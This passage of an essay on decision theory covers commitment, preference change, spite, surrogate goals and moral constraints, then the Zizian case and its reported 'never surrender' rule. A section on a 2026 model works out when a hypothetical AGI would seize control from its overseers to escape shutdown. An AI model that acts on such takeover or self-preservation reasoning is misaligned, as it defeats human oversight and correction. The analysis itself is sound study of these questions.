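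An FDT nation chooses much the same opponents, and both nations rely on the same estimates of how likely an attack is with and without the policy. MacIntosh's nation ends up with values that pick out particular enemies, but it arrived at those values by applying an ordinary decision rule to its earlier values and its beliefs. It also has to change its values before a rival decides whether to attack, because a new preference, like a new commitment, can't deter him afterward.

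### Does changing a value defeat it?

A nation that wants to minimise harm seems to abandon that aim if it comes to want retaliation. MacIntosh tested this worry with the Gift Dilemma. Someone will give Ann a thing she badly wants, but only if she first develops a strong desire not to have it. If her desire changes, she gets the gift and dislikes having it.

MacIntosh thought Ann should change if all she wants is to own the thing, but not if she also wants to enjoy owning it, because the change would spoil her enjoyment. He compared the first case to making a will. People want their families to inherit their money, and the inheritance satisfies that preference even though the person who made the will isn't alive to see it.

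MacIntosh is less tolerant of adaptive preferences, which people form because they can't have what they wanted. In *We Have Met the Grey Zone and He is Us*, he gives the example of someone who can't get Scotch and comes to prefer beer. Telling a man that he will get used to losing his arm doesn't make it rational for him to want to lose it. Adapting this way makes a loss easier to bear but doesn't prevent it, whereas the nation's change of preferences makes peace more likely.

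This distinction is clear before an attack but harder to apply to the five nations in a hundred that were attacked despite their policy. By their old values, these nations are now about to do the worst thing they could. MacIntosh answered that they no longer hold those values and so have nothing to regret. But the people their missiles will kill can still object, and so could anyone who shares the old values.

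Kavka described changes of this kind as corruption. MacIntosh replied that the charge requires a standard the changed agent fails to meet. The only standard available was the agent's old preferences, which had favored the change. He thought appealing to objective values wouldn't remove the puzzle, because it might be objectively good to have the preference even if it were objectively bad to act on it.

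Lewis and Kavka had also doubted that a newly acquired wish for revenge would fit with the nation's other desires. MacIntosh agreed that adding an isolated desire wouldn't be enough. The nation has to change its whole ranking of preferences so that, after an attack by a deterrable enemy, nothing matters more to it than retaliating. Otherwise, the ranking should stay as close as possible to the old one. In the toxin puzzle, for example, Ann should come to want to drink that particular glass without coming to like nausea in general. MacIntosh left open whether human beings can change their preferences just by seeing that they would benefit. If they need years of conditioning, they should take that burden into account too.

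### Deciding what to care about

MacIntosh later applied the idea to rivals who take a little at a time. Suppose a thief steals one penny from Ann, then another. Each penny is worth less than the trouble of punishing him, but if she never responds, he will eventually take everything. No particular penny stands out as the one to fight over. Ann could decide to punish him when he takes the thirty-seventh, but when he does, that penny still won't be worth the trouble.

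MacIntosh proposes that Ann pick a penny at random, for example by throwing a dart, and then come to regard its theft as an outrage. She has to want to punish that theft for its own sake, or she will keep putting off the punishment. He denies that a country could learn when to respond by studying the facts of such a conflict, because it must first decide what it cares about and how much.

Strong feelings about a boundary can also waste effort. MacIntosh mentioned the Cold War slogan "better dead than red", which made people resolute against communism but also led them to spend resources on trivial signs of it. The thief can use the same method. If he decides that Ann was never entitled to the pennies, her resistance will outrage him. MacIntosh acknowledged that both sides are then playing Chicken. Two drivers who each value a crash at 0 crash every time they meet, and neither later wishes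 they had swerved.

He proposed that rivals could escape by revising their values so that each cares about the other's welfare, provided that the other does the same. If Ann and Ben each count the other's payoff as much as their own, they both score 4 when just one of them swerves, 0 when both do, and −200 when they crash. They still have to settle who will swerve, but neither minds doing it.

### Anger as a commitment

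The economist Robert Frank argued that people's emotions already give them preferences that work as commitments. In *Passions within Reason* (1988), he imagined a man named Jones who owns a $200 briefcase that Smith would like to steal. If Smith takes it, Jones can get it back by going to court, but the day in court will cost him $300 in earnings. If Jones cares only about money, he won't go to court, and Smith can safely take the briefcase. If Smith knows that theft would make Jones furious enough to go to court anyway, he will probably leave it alone.

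A theft costs Jones $200 if he is calm and lets it go, and $300 if he is hot-tempered and goes to court. Being known for his temper therefore saves him money on average if it prevents more than a third of the thefts he would suffer if he were calm. Once a theft has happened, he would save $100 by letting it go, but he is angry and wants to go to court.

Jones gets angry whether or not the thief knew about his temper, so he will prosecute even a thief who had never heard of him. He therefore fights some people whom an FDT agent would let off. But his anger is selective in a way that FDT isn't. He is furious with a thief but not with a customer who outbids him for a briefcase, because he believes the thief has wronged him. His anger therefore depends on the kind of moral baseline that distinguished the bank from the robber.

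### How firm preferences evolve

Frank thought that natural selection could favour such emotions. The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari formalised this idea in *Explaining Reciprocal Behavior in Simple Strategic Games* (1992). In their approach, people choose rationally given their preferences, but those preferences evolve according to how well people do materially. A preference that leads people to act against their material interests can spread if other people treat them better because of it.

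We can apply their approach to Chicken. Suppose the payoffs measure how successfully drivers reproduce. When two ordinary drivers meet, each chooses at random whether to swerve, as in the equilibrium described earlier, and they average about −0.05. Now suppose a few proud drivers appear, who don't mind crashing even though it harms them as much as anyone else. If everyone can recognise them, ordinary drivers swerve when they meet one, and the proud driver gets 5.

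As proud drivers multiply, they increasingly meet and crash into each other. Their advantage disappears when they make up about 4.9% of the population. By then crashes are about twice as common as before, and drivers of both kinds average −0.09. The trait spreads because it helps drivers who have it, but it leaves the population worse off.

If other drivers can't recognise the proud ones, they can't make way only for them. A rare proud driver then meets drivers who swerve about 95% of the time and gets an average payoff of −0.05, the same as everybody else. The trait spreads only if it is visible and other drivers adapt to it.

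Frank believed that people reveal their feelings through signs that are hard to fake, such as blushing and certain facial expressions. In experiments he ran with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, strangers who had talked for half an hour predicted better than chance who would betray the others in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The signs can't be perfect, though, because people have more to gain by imitating them when others trust them more.

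MacIntosh's nation also needs its rival to see that it would want to retaliate, just as an FDT agent needs others to predict its policy. Values may be easier to detect than decision rules, because people can often see anger in a face. Someone who says that she follows FDT and will therefore refuse to pay could easily be bluffing.

### Spite

Proud Ann hates losing but doesn't care what a crash does to Ben. If she were spiteful, she would value his losses for their own sake. Suppose each unit that Ben loses is worth k units to her. When he goes straight, swerving gives her −1 − 5k and crashing gives her −100 + 100k. She prefers to crash if k is above about 0.94.

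If Ben would lose 1,000 in a crash instead of 100, she prefers crashing whenever k is above about 0.1. A spiteful agent therefore has most reason to fight people who have a lot to lose. She may also attack people who have made no demands, because she benefits from hurting them. Switching her from CDT to FDT wouldn't help, since she now wants to crash.

If Ann and Ben each value the other's loss as highly as their own gain, whatever one gains, the other loses. Both go straight, and no coin toss or payment could make both happier than the crash does. MacIntosh calls this total conflict and distinguishes it from a dispute in which both sides want something only one can have, but neither cares whether the other suffers.

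MacIntosh thinks total conflict is rare, and that disputes over a single prize are often less hopeless than they seem. Two hockey players who each want to earn a million dollars a year can both succeed, but if each wants to be the best-paid player, one must be disappointed. Even then, a player may want the top salary only as proof of respect, which he could get in another way. MacIntosh therefore advises rivals to find out why each wants the prize before they fight over it.

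### Surrogate goals

Other people can also threaten what an agent values. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an agent with unusual values is more vulnerable to such threats, because few others will retaliate on its behalf and the threatener is unlikely to share those values.

Tobias Baumann, a researcher on risks of extreme suffering, proposed that such an agent could protect itself by acquiring an extra value. In *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats* (2018), he suggested giving an AI system a strong wish to prevent something harmless, such as the existence of a platinum sphere of one exact diameter. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere, and carrying out that threat would harm nothing the system was originally meant to protect.

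Suppose Ann's house is worth $1,000,000 to her, and she comes to care about a china dog just as much. A blackmailer who would have threatened to burn down the house may now threaten to smash the dog, which is easier and safer. If he mistakenly targets nine in every 10,000 people who refuse blackmail, a policy of refusing used to cost Ann $900 on average. If he does switch to the dog, the policy costs her almost nothing by her old values, although by her new values losing the dog is as bad as losing the house.

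For this to work, Ann has to respond to threats against the dog exactly as she would have responded to threats against the house. If she wouldn't mind losing the dog, the blackmailer will go back to threatening the house. If she gives in more readily to save it, she will attract more demands. Smashing the dog is also easier than burning down the house, so people who would never have risked prison for arson may start threatening her. And a spiteful enemy who wants her to lose her home won't be satisfied with smashing the dog.

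Aliceland and Bobbesia sent unarmed leaders to the desert for a similar purpose, but both countries had to agree to send them, whereas Ann can become fond of the dog without anyone's consent.

### Moral side constraints

Nozick used the term "side constraint" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) for a moral limit on what an agent may do in pursuit of its goals. A person whose goal is to minimise killing might kill one innocent person to stop someone else from killing five, but a person who treats not killing the innocent as a constraint won't.

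A nation with an absolute constraint against killing innocent people, or intending to, can't adopt the retaliatory policy in Gauthier's example, so it scores 0.65 when it could have scored 0.95. Lewis pointed out that if forming the deterrent intention is wrong, the paradox of deterrence doesn't arise. MacIntosh said the same of an agent whose strongest preference is to follow a principle against corrupting its own character. Becoming a retaliator isn't the best option for such an agent, given everything it cares about.

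MacIntosh added that an agent has to rank either minimising harm or preserving its character above the other, because in this situation they require opposite things. Two nations with the same decision rule and the same rival may therefore adopt opposite policies if one ranks preserving its character above minimising harm and the other doesn't.

A constraint can also distinguish the bank from the robber, which the payoffs couldn't do. A robber who refuses to use threats to take what belongs to others will leave his explosives at home, even if using them would be worth 9.7 to him. A bank with the same constraint may still wire its vault. But the constraint stops the robber only if he agrees that the money belongs to the bank. If he thinks the bank stole it from his family, he may consider the robbery permissible.

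Opponents who know about an agent's constraints can exploit them. An enemy who is sure that a nation will never fire on a city can hide its missiles in one. The nation might assign a heavy penalty to firing on a city instead of ruling it out, but then a large enough gain could outweigh the penalty.

### An AI system and its overseers

A recent model of conflict between an AI system and the people in charge of it uses a penalty of this kind. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers a hypothetical AGI, an AI system with general abilities at least equal to a human's. It earns 1 unit of reward at each step while it keeps running. Its overseers shut it down with probability p at each step, unless it pays a one-time cost C to seize control, which always succeeds. A reward one step later counts for γ times as much as the same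 reward now, so a patient agent has a γ close to 1. The two options are worth

cooperating: 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)), and

seizing control: γ/(1 − γ) − C.

If an agent's discount factor γ is 0.99 and its risk of shutdown p is 1% per step, cooperating is worth 50.25 and seizing control is worth 99 − C, where C is the reward it loses by confronting its overseers. The agent confronts them if C is less than 48.75 steps' worth of reward. If γ is 0.9 and p is 10%, it does so only if C is below 3.74. If γ is 0.5, it cooperates even when p is 50% and C is zero. All these agents maximise expected reward, so they have the same decision rule.

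Saklakov represents an agent that cares about human control by making C, its loss from confrontation, larger than anything it could gain, and proves that such an agent never confronts anyone. This follows directly from the assumption about C and doesn't help anyone build such an agent. His own thresholds don't support his broader claim that almost any agent without such values would eventually seize control. A patient agent facing a 1% risk cooperates if C is 50. If seizing control could fail and failure meant shutdown, that agent would need about a 51% chance of success even if C were zero.

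Saklakov argues that there can be no stable peace if the agent loses nothing by confronting its overseers, because they will expect a confrontation and try to shut the agent down first. Their fear can also create the conflict they want to avoid. If it leads them to raise the risk of shutdown from 1% to 2% per step, the loss needed to deter the agent from confronting them rises from 48.75 to about 65. An agent that would lose 50 by confronting them would have cooperated at the lower risk, but it now seizes control.

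## What does the Zizian case show about a rule of never surrendering?

Ann, Ben and the nation with the missiles are imaginary, and each example specifies what they know about their opponents. Critics say that a real group, known to outsiders as the Zizians, had a much simpler rule of never giving in to coercion by anyone. Prosecutors have charged several people linked to the group with violent crimes, and people interested in decision theory have argued about whether the rule contributed to the violence.

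### The group and the prosecutions

The name "Zizian" comes from Jack LaSota, who wrote a blog as Ziz. According to The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial*, authorities have described her as the apparent leader of an "extremist group". One sympathiser said there was no organisation to lead, only people who read each other's blogs and argued online. People use the name both for readers who liked the blog and for the much smaller number facing charges, so a claim about one group may not be true of the other.

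The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* describes young computer scientists who appear to share radical beliefs on subjects including veganism, animal rights and artificial intelligence. It links six deaths to the group. One member died in 2022 during an attack on a landlord in California. Later that year, the parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, were shot dead in Pennsylvania. The landlord was killed in January 2025. Three days later, border agent David Maland and group member Felix Bauckholt died in a shootout after a traffic stop in Vermont.

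Prosecutors accuse Bauckholt's companion, Teresa Youngblut, of opening fire on the agents and are seeking the death penalty. She has pleaded not guilty to murder. Two other people face trial over the 2022 attack on the landlord, and another is charged with killing him. Zajko has been called a person of interest in her parents' deaths, which is not a charge.

Police arrested LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank in Maryland in February 2025. The Maryland charges against them concern drugs, guns, trespassing and hindering a police officer, not any of the deaths. LaSota also faces a federal charge of being an armed fugitive, and Zajko faces one of lying to a gun dealer in Vermont.

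In February 2026, seven people linked to the group were in jail in three states, and none of their cases had gone to trial. The Maryland trial, due to start that month, had been postponed until June. The Independent's *Member of Zizians group linked to deaths in several states bailed out* reported soon afterwards that Blank had left jail on $15,000 bail, while LaSota and Zajko remained in custody. The prosecutors' evidence was still untested in court, and the charges don't establish anyone's motives.

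### Where the reported rule comes from

The best-known account of the group's thinking is *The Zizians*, written by an opponent under the pseudonym Apollo Mojave to warn people not to join. According to Mojave, the group starts from functional decision theory (FDT) and concludes that surrender is never valid. The group reportedly reasons that a person who gives in to coercion has chosen a strategy that attracts it, whereas fighting bitterly makes coercion not worth attempting.

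Mojave quotes Ziz's blog on several subjects, but not on the rule of never surrendering. The blog later went offline, and people who remember it disagree with parts of Mojave's account. Mojave says the group held Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian morality, but one reader recalled that Ziz had explicitly denied following Bentham. According to someone who listened to an interview with a sympathiser, the sympathiser denied that Ziz believed in always escalating, but also mentioned that rebels were not supposed to surrender. It is therefore uncertain whether Ziz held the rule as Mojave states it.

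If she did, the rule goes well beyond FDT, which recommends paying a blackmailer who is likely enough to target people who would refuse. "Never surrender" has no such threshold, so someone who follows it doesn't need to estimate how an opponent would respond to refusal.

### The prisoner and the bear

A thought experiment attributed to Ziz illustrates the reasoning. Suppose an emperor has captured Ann and plans to release his bear, because he enjoys watching it chase people. She can't outrun the bear, but she has a 25% chance of tiring it out by dodging around trees. The emperor would rather free people who won't run, since they spoil the bear's training. Ann shouts that she will stand still and bare her throat. The emperor can read faces with 99% accuracy. Before opening the cage, he tells her that she will run, and that he would have let her go if she had been telling the truth.

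Let a be the emperor's accuracy. If Ann's policy is to stand still, he recognises this with probability a and frees her. Otherwise the bear kills her, so her chance of survival is a. If her policy is to run, he recognises that with probability a and releases the bear, which she escapes a quarter of the time. With probability 1 − a he wrongly thinks that she would stand still, and frees her. Her chance of survival is then

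0.25a + (1 − a) = 1 − 0.75a.

Standing still is the better policy when the accuracy, a, is greater than 1 − 0.75a, which means above 4/7, or about 57%. At 99% accuracy, this policy gives her a 99% chance of being freed by the emperor and a 1% chance of being killed by the bear, compared with about a 26% chance of survival for running.

Once the bear is loose, however, Ann has a 25% chance if she runs and none if she stands still. A reader who linked to Ziz's post on the subject said Ziz thought the prisoner should stand still even then.

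The required accuracy is low because running is nearly as bad for Ann as standing still in front of the bear. The required accuracy is 1/(2 − r), where r is her chance of escaping when she runs.

| Chance of escape by running | Standing still is the better policy if accuracy exceeds |
|---|---|
| **0%** | 50% |
| **25%** | 57% |
| **90%** | 91% |
| **99.9%** | 99.9% |

Most demands people face in ordinary life belong near the bottom of this table. Someone who obeys a police officer or pays a disputed bill usually loses something, but far less than three quarters of their chance of survival. An argument that is strong for the prisoner may therefore be very weak for a tenant or a driver.

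The emperor's accuracy also has to apply to people like Ann. If 99 prisoners in every 100 would run, an emperor who tells everybody "you will run" is right 99% of the time. But he never frees anyone, so a policy of standing still means certain death. Ann needs to know how often he recognises people who would stand still. If he recognises every runner, standing still is the better policy only if he also recognises more than a quarter of those who would stand still. A participant in an online discussion of the case thought it would be strange for Ann to be so confident in the 99% figure. She would need to know how the emperor had treated people who felt as resolute as she does.

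### After the cage has opened

People online have disagreed about whether Ann should run once the bear is out. One critic of FDT thought she should, because no choice of hers can put the bear back in its cage. The critic made the same point with a version of mechanical blackmail in which refusing to pay activates a curse that kills both the victim and the blackmailer. A reputation for refusing may discourage later blackmailers and so make up for the money an agent lost by refusing, but it can't benefit an agent that has died.

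A defender of FDT replied that the critic was confusing two kinds of order. The emperor opens the cage before Ann acts, but he does so because of what he expects her to do. The defender argued that if she were going to stand still, he would have foreseen it and kept the cage shut. This reply works for a perfect predictor, but not for the 100 prisoners in 10,000 whom a 99% accurate emperor misjudges. As with the unlucky refusers of blackmail, an FDT supporter has to defend these prisoners' choice by appealing to the policy that saved the rest.

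Another defender treated Ann's choice as a commitment, and thought it made no sense to blame her for keeping it, because such a commitment protects only people who would keep it. The critic answered that the world is unpredictable enough for real people to get trapped by such commitments and hurt themselves. Gauthier and Lewis had the same disagreement, and the arguments don't change when the outcome is fatal.

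Some participants objected to treating death as a special case. If an opponent knows that Ann will do anything to stay alive, he can demand everything she has. They thought this was a more serious weakness than being willing to die rather than give in. Whether they were right depends on what Ann values besides her own survival, which FDT does not specify.

Another argument for refusing doesn't depend on FDT. A blackmailer who gets $1,000 has learned that his victim pays, so he can keep coming back for more until she has nothing left. An agent following causal decision theory can foresee this and refuse the first demand. This reason disappears when someone can't come back or has no use for repeated concessions. Others pointed out that one can describe a curse that works only once, and the bear is a danger of that kind. But many real blackmailers can return, so people have an ordinary reason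 to refuse them.

Another participant argued that if a person who would never pay gets blackmailed anyway, her policy must not have influenced the blackmailer. An attack is evidence for this. Suppose Ann would stand still, and thinks beforehand that there is a 10% chance that the emperor releases the bear on everyone. When he opens the cage, she should raise that probability to about 92%, because an emperor who reads faces would rarely release the bear on someone who would stand still. She still can't be certain, because a 99% accurate emperor sometimes makes mistakes. If he had opened the cage without looking at her, she would know that her policy hadn't affected him, and an FDT agent would run.

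The critic also claimed that standing still makes sense only if Ann thinks of herself as an agent spread across many real worlds, in most of which she goes free. Another participant replied that the other worlds are just a way of talking about probabilities. The survival chances calculated above don't require any other world to exist. A defender of FDT can believe that there is only one Ann and that she is about to die because she was unlucky.

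### Unequal power

Mojave thought the reported rule often gives good advice, but that Ziz and her followers apply it without considering how powerful the other side is. People who follow the rule but can't hurt their opponents much are likely to end up in jail or dead.

Mojave's example is a 2019 protest at Camp Meeker, California, where the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, was holding a reunion. Five people arrived in masks and black robes. Police followed their procedure for a mass shooting and sent several cars, a SWAT team and a helicopter. Eyewitnesses quoted by Mojave said the protesters screamed at the officers around them. The protesters turned out to be unarmed. Police arrested four of them and released the fifth without charges.

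Mojave admitted to speculating about the protesters' motives, but thought the rule probably played an important part. The evidence for this is weak, because people surrounded by armed police may scream out of fear or anger, and shouting during an arrest isn't the same as fighting to avoid one.

A weak agent can deter a strong one if its refusal deprives the strong one of what it wanted, so unequal power also can't be the whole explanation of when refusal fails. The prisoner is far weaker than the emperor, but a policy of standing still usually saves her, because he wants a chase that only she can provide. The victim of mechanical blackmail doesn't need the power to hurt the blackmailer either, since the blackmailer's own program will do that if the victim refuses. By contrast, police who want to clear a site can carry people away, so protesters who refuse to leave can delay them but usually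 can't stop them.

### Opponents who don't adapt

A related explanation is that the other side wasn't choosing its targets by how they would respond. One participant in the online discussions argued that the argument for escalating fails when people aren't oppressing anyone strategically. Someone who resists such people may walk into bullets meant for someone else, without having gained any influence over what those people do. How much one agent's choice depends on another's policy is an empirical question, and this participant thought the dependence is weak in most situations.

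This criticism fits the police at Camp Meeker well. They came because of what the scene looked like, and they would have come whether or not the five protesters were the sort of people who give in. As with blackmail, a policy of resisting is worthwhile only if the police are far more likely to confront people who would comply than people who would resist, and officers answering a call about a suspected shooting don't choose whom to confront on that basis.

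A visible readiness to fight may even make a confrontation more likely, just as firmness provokes one of the opponents in the four-opponent table. The masks and robes made the protesters look dangerous. According to The Independent, authorities had watched Youngblut and Bauckholt for several days before the Vermont shooting because a hotel employee had reported seeing them with guns and black tactical gear. Whatever the two intended, their appearance attracted police attention.

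Police also have reasons not to yield. If officers withdrew whenever someone resisted, more people would resist. To prevent this, a police force can adopt a policy of overcoming resistance even when a particular arrest isn't worth the trouble. A person who never surrenders then faces an institution that doesn't back down either and can send more officers.

The bear example shows how much such opponents matter. Suppose some emperors read faces with 99% accuracy and others release the bear on everyone. If Ann can't tell them apart, standing still is the better policy until about 75% of emperors are indiscriminate. But if running gave her a 90% chance of escape, standing still would be worse once more than about 9% were indiscriminate. When yielding is fairly safe, a few opponents who don't adapt are enough to make never yielding a bad policy.

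### Was functional decision theory misapplied?

Someone who refuses to yield to opponents that don't adapt is not following FDT's advice. If an FDT agent thinks a police officer would act the same way whatever the agent's policy, it will treat the officer like the boulder above Ann's house. The critic who wanted Ann to run blamed the theory itself, mistakenly arguing that it treats everything as depending fully on the agent's choice.

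A person could still misuse the theory by getting those beliefs wrong. Some participants thought that people who spend much time on puzzles about perfect predictors start to expect such predictors in real life. Another suggested that people under extreme stress may feel that everyone around them is modelling their choices, and so greatly overestimate their own influence. That participant called part of this idea very speculative, and another doubted that such a state of mind was common.

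No one could have calculated the right response to a landlord or a police officer from FDT alone. When a sympathiser said that Ziz had "done the math", a participant objected that the theory is still incomplete and that even its formal parts would take far too much computation. A person who claims to follow FDT in a real dispute therefore relies mostly on their judgement of the other people in it.

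These explanations describe how someone might have gone wrong, but the evidence that any of the accused reasoned this way is weak. The critic claimed that FDT led several people to destroy themselves or get killed. When asked for evidence, the critic conceded that no one could say for certain that the theory alone had led to any of those events.

### How were the opponents chosen?

Misjudging an opponent's power or its response to firmness could explain why a fight went badly, but not why someone fought a particular landlord or organisation.

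A rule of never surrendering narrows the set of possible opponents a little, because it applies only to people who make demands. Landlords demand rent and police officers give orders, so someone who follows the rule is likely to clash with both. But employers, courts and tax collectors make demands too, and the rule applies equally to all of them. It also doesn't cover conflicts that its followers start. For example, Mojave doesn't describe the Center for Applied Rationality as demanding anything from the people who came to protest at its reunion.

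One participant in the online discussions similarly argued that a rule of always escalating gives people no more reason to fight someone nearby than to fight the head of a company that farms animals. The participant added that if people care about animal suffering above all, a decision rule that reflects their values should direct them to whatever reduces it most. The participant thought this could not be killing people who eat meat, because persuading one person to become vegan would spare at least as many animals and is legal.

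The group's reported moral beliefs explain more about the protest. According to Mojave, Ziz gave animals roughly the same moral worth as humans and feared that an AI system built around human values might allow terrible treatment of animals to continue. On this view, people who work on such systems without caring about animals are helping to build a kind of hell. A leaflet prepared for the Camp Meeker protest threatened punishment for anyone who did so. These beliefs could lead the group to single out an organisation with ties to AI research even if it had never threatened anyone.

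Mojave also reports that Ziz divided people into "good" and "nongood", put about 95% of them in the second group, and thought that they could not change. Ziz was less definite in a passage that other readers have quoted, where she wrote that her best guess was that people's deepest values hardly change. Some of these readers concluded that members of the group felt justified in using violence against most people because they saw most people as irredeemable. If they are right, the belief works by changing what a person values or permits, since someone who thinks that most people cannot improve morally may care less about harming them or drop a constraint against it.

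The same belief doesn't support a policy of never surrendering, though. People with bad values may still respond to incentives, as the mechanical blackmailer does, and in that case refusing them may be worthwhile. If "irredeemable" means that they will attack whatever anyone does, they are like the undeterrable opponent in the table, and the nation does better by yielding to them.

The sympathiser who denied that there was an organisation attributed the group's extreme actions mainly to radical veganism and anarchism, not to decision theory. Others replied that very few people with those beliefs kill anyone, and that the actions seemed reckless and ineffective even by the group's own aims. They argued that more unusual beliefs could therefore have played a part. Still others pointed to earlier political violence by the Red Army Faction in West Germany and the Weather Underground in the United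 States, neither of which needed an unusual decision theory to find enemies.

Opponents can also disagree about who is coercing whom. Prosecutors accuse Youngblut of opening fire on the border agents. In a court filing quoted by The Independent, Zajko accused the government of murdering Bauckholt and framing Youngblut. Which account someone accepts will determine whether they see a refusal to yield as resistance or as an attack on officers doing their job.

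Moral beliefs as sweeping as those Mojave describes still leave nearly everyone as a possible opponent. Explaining why a conflict arose with one landlord and not with his neighbours would require knowing what had happened between the people involved.
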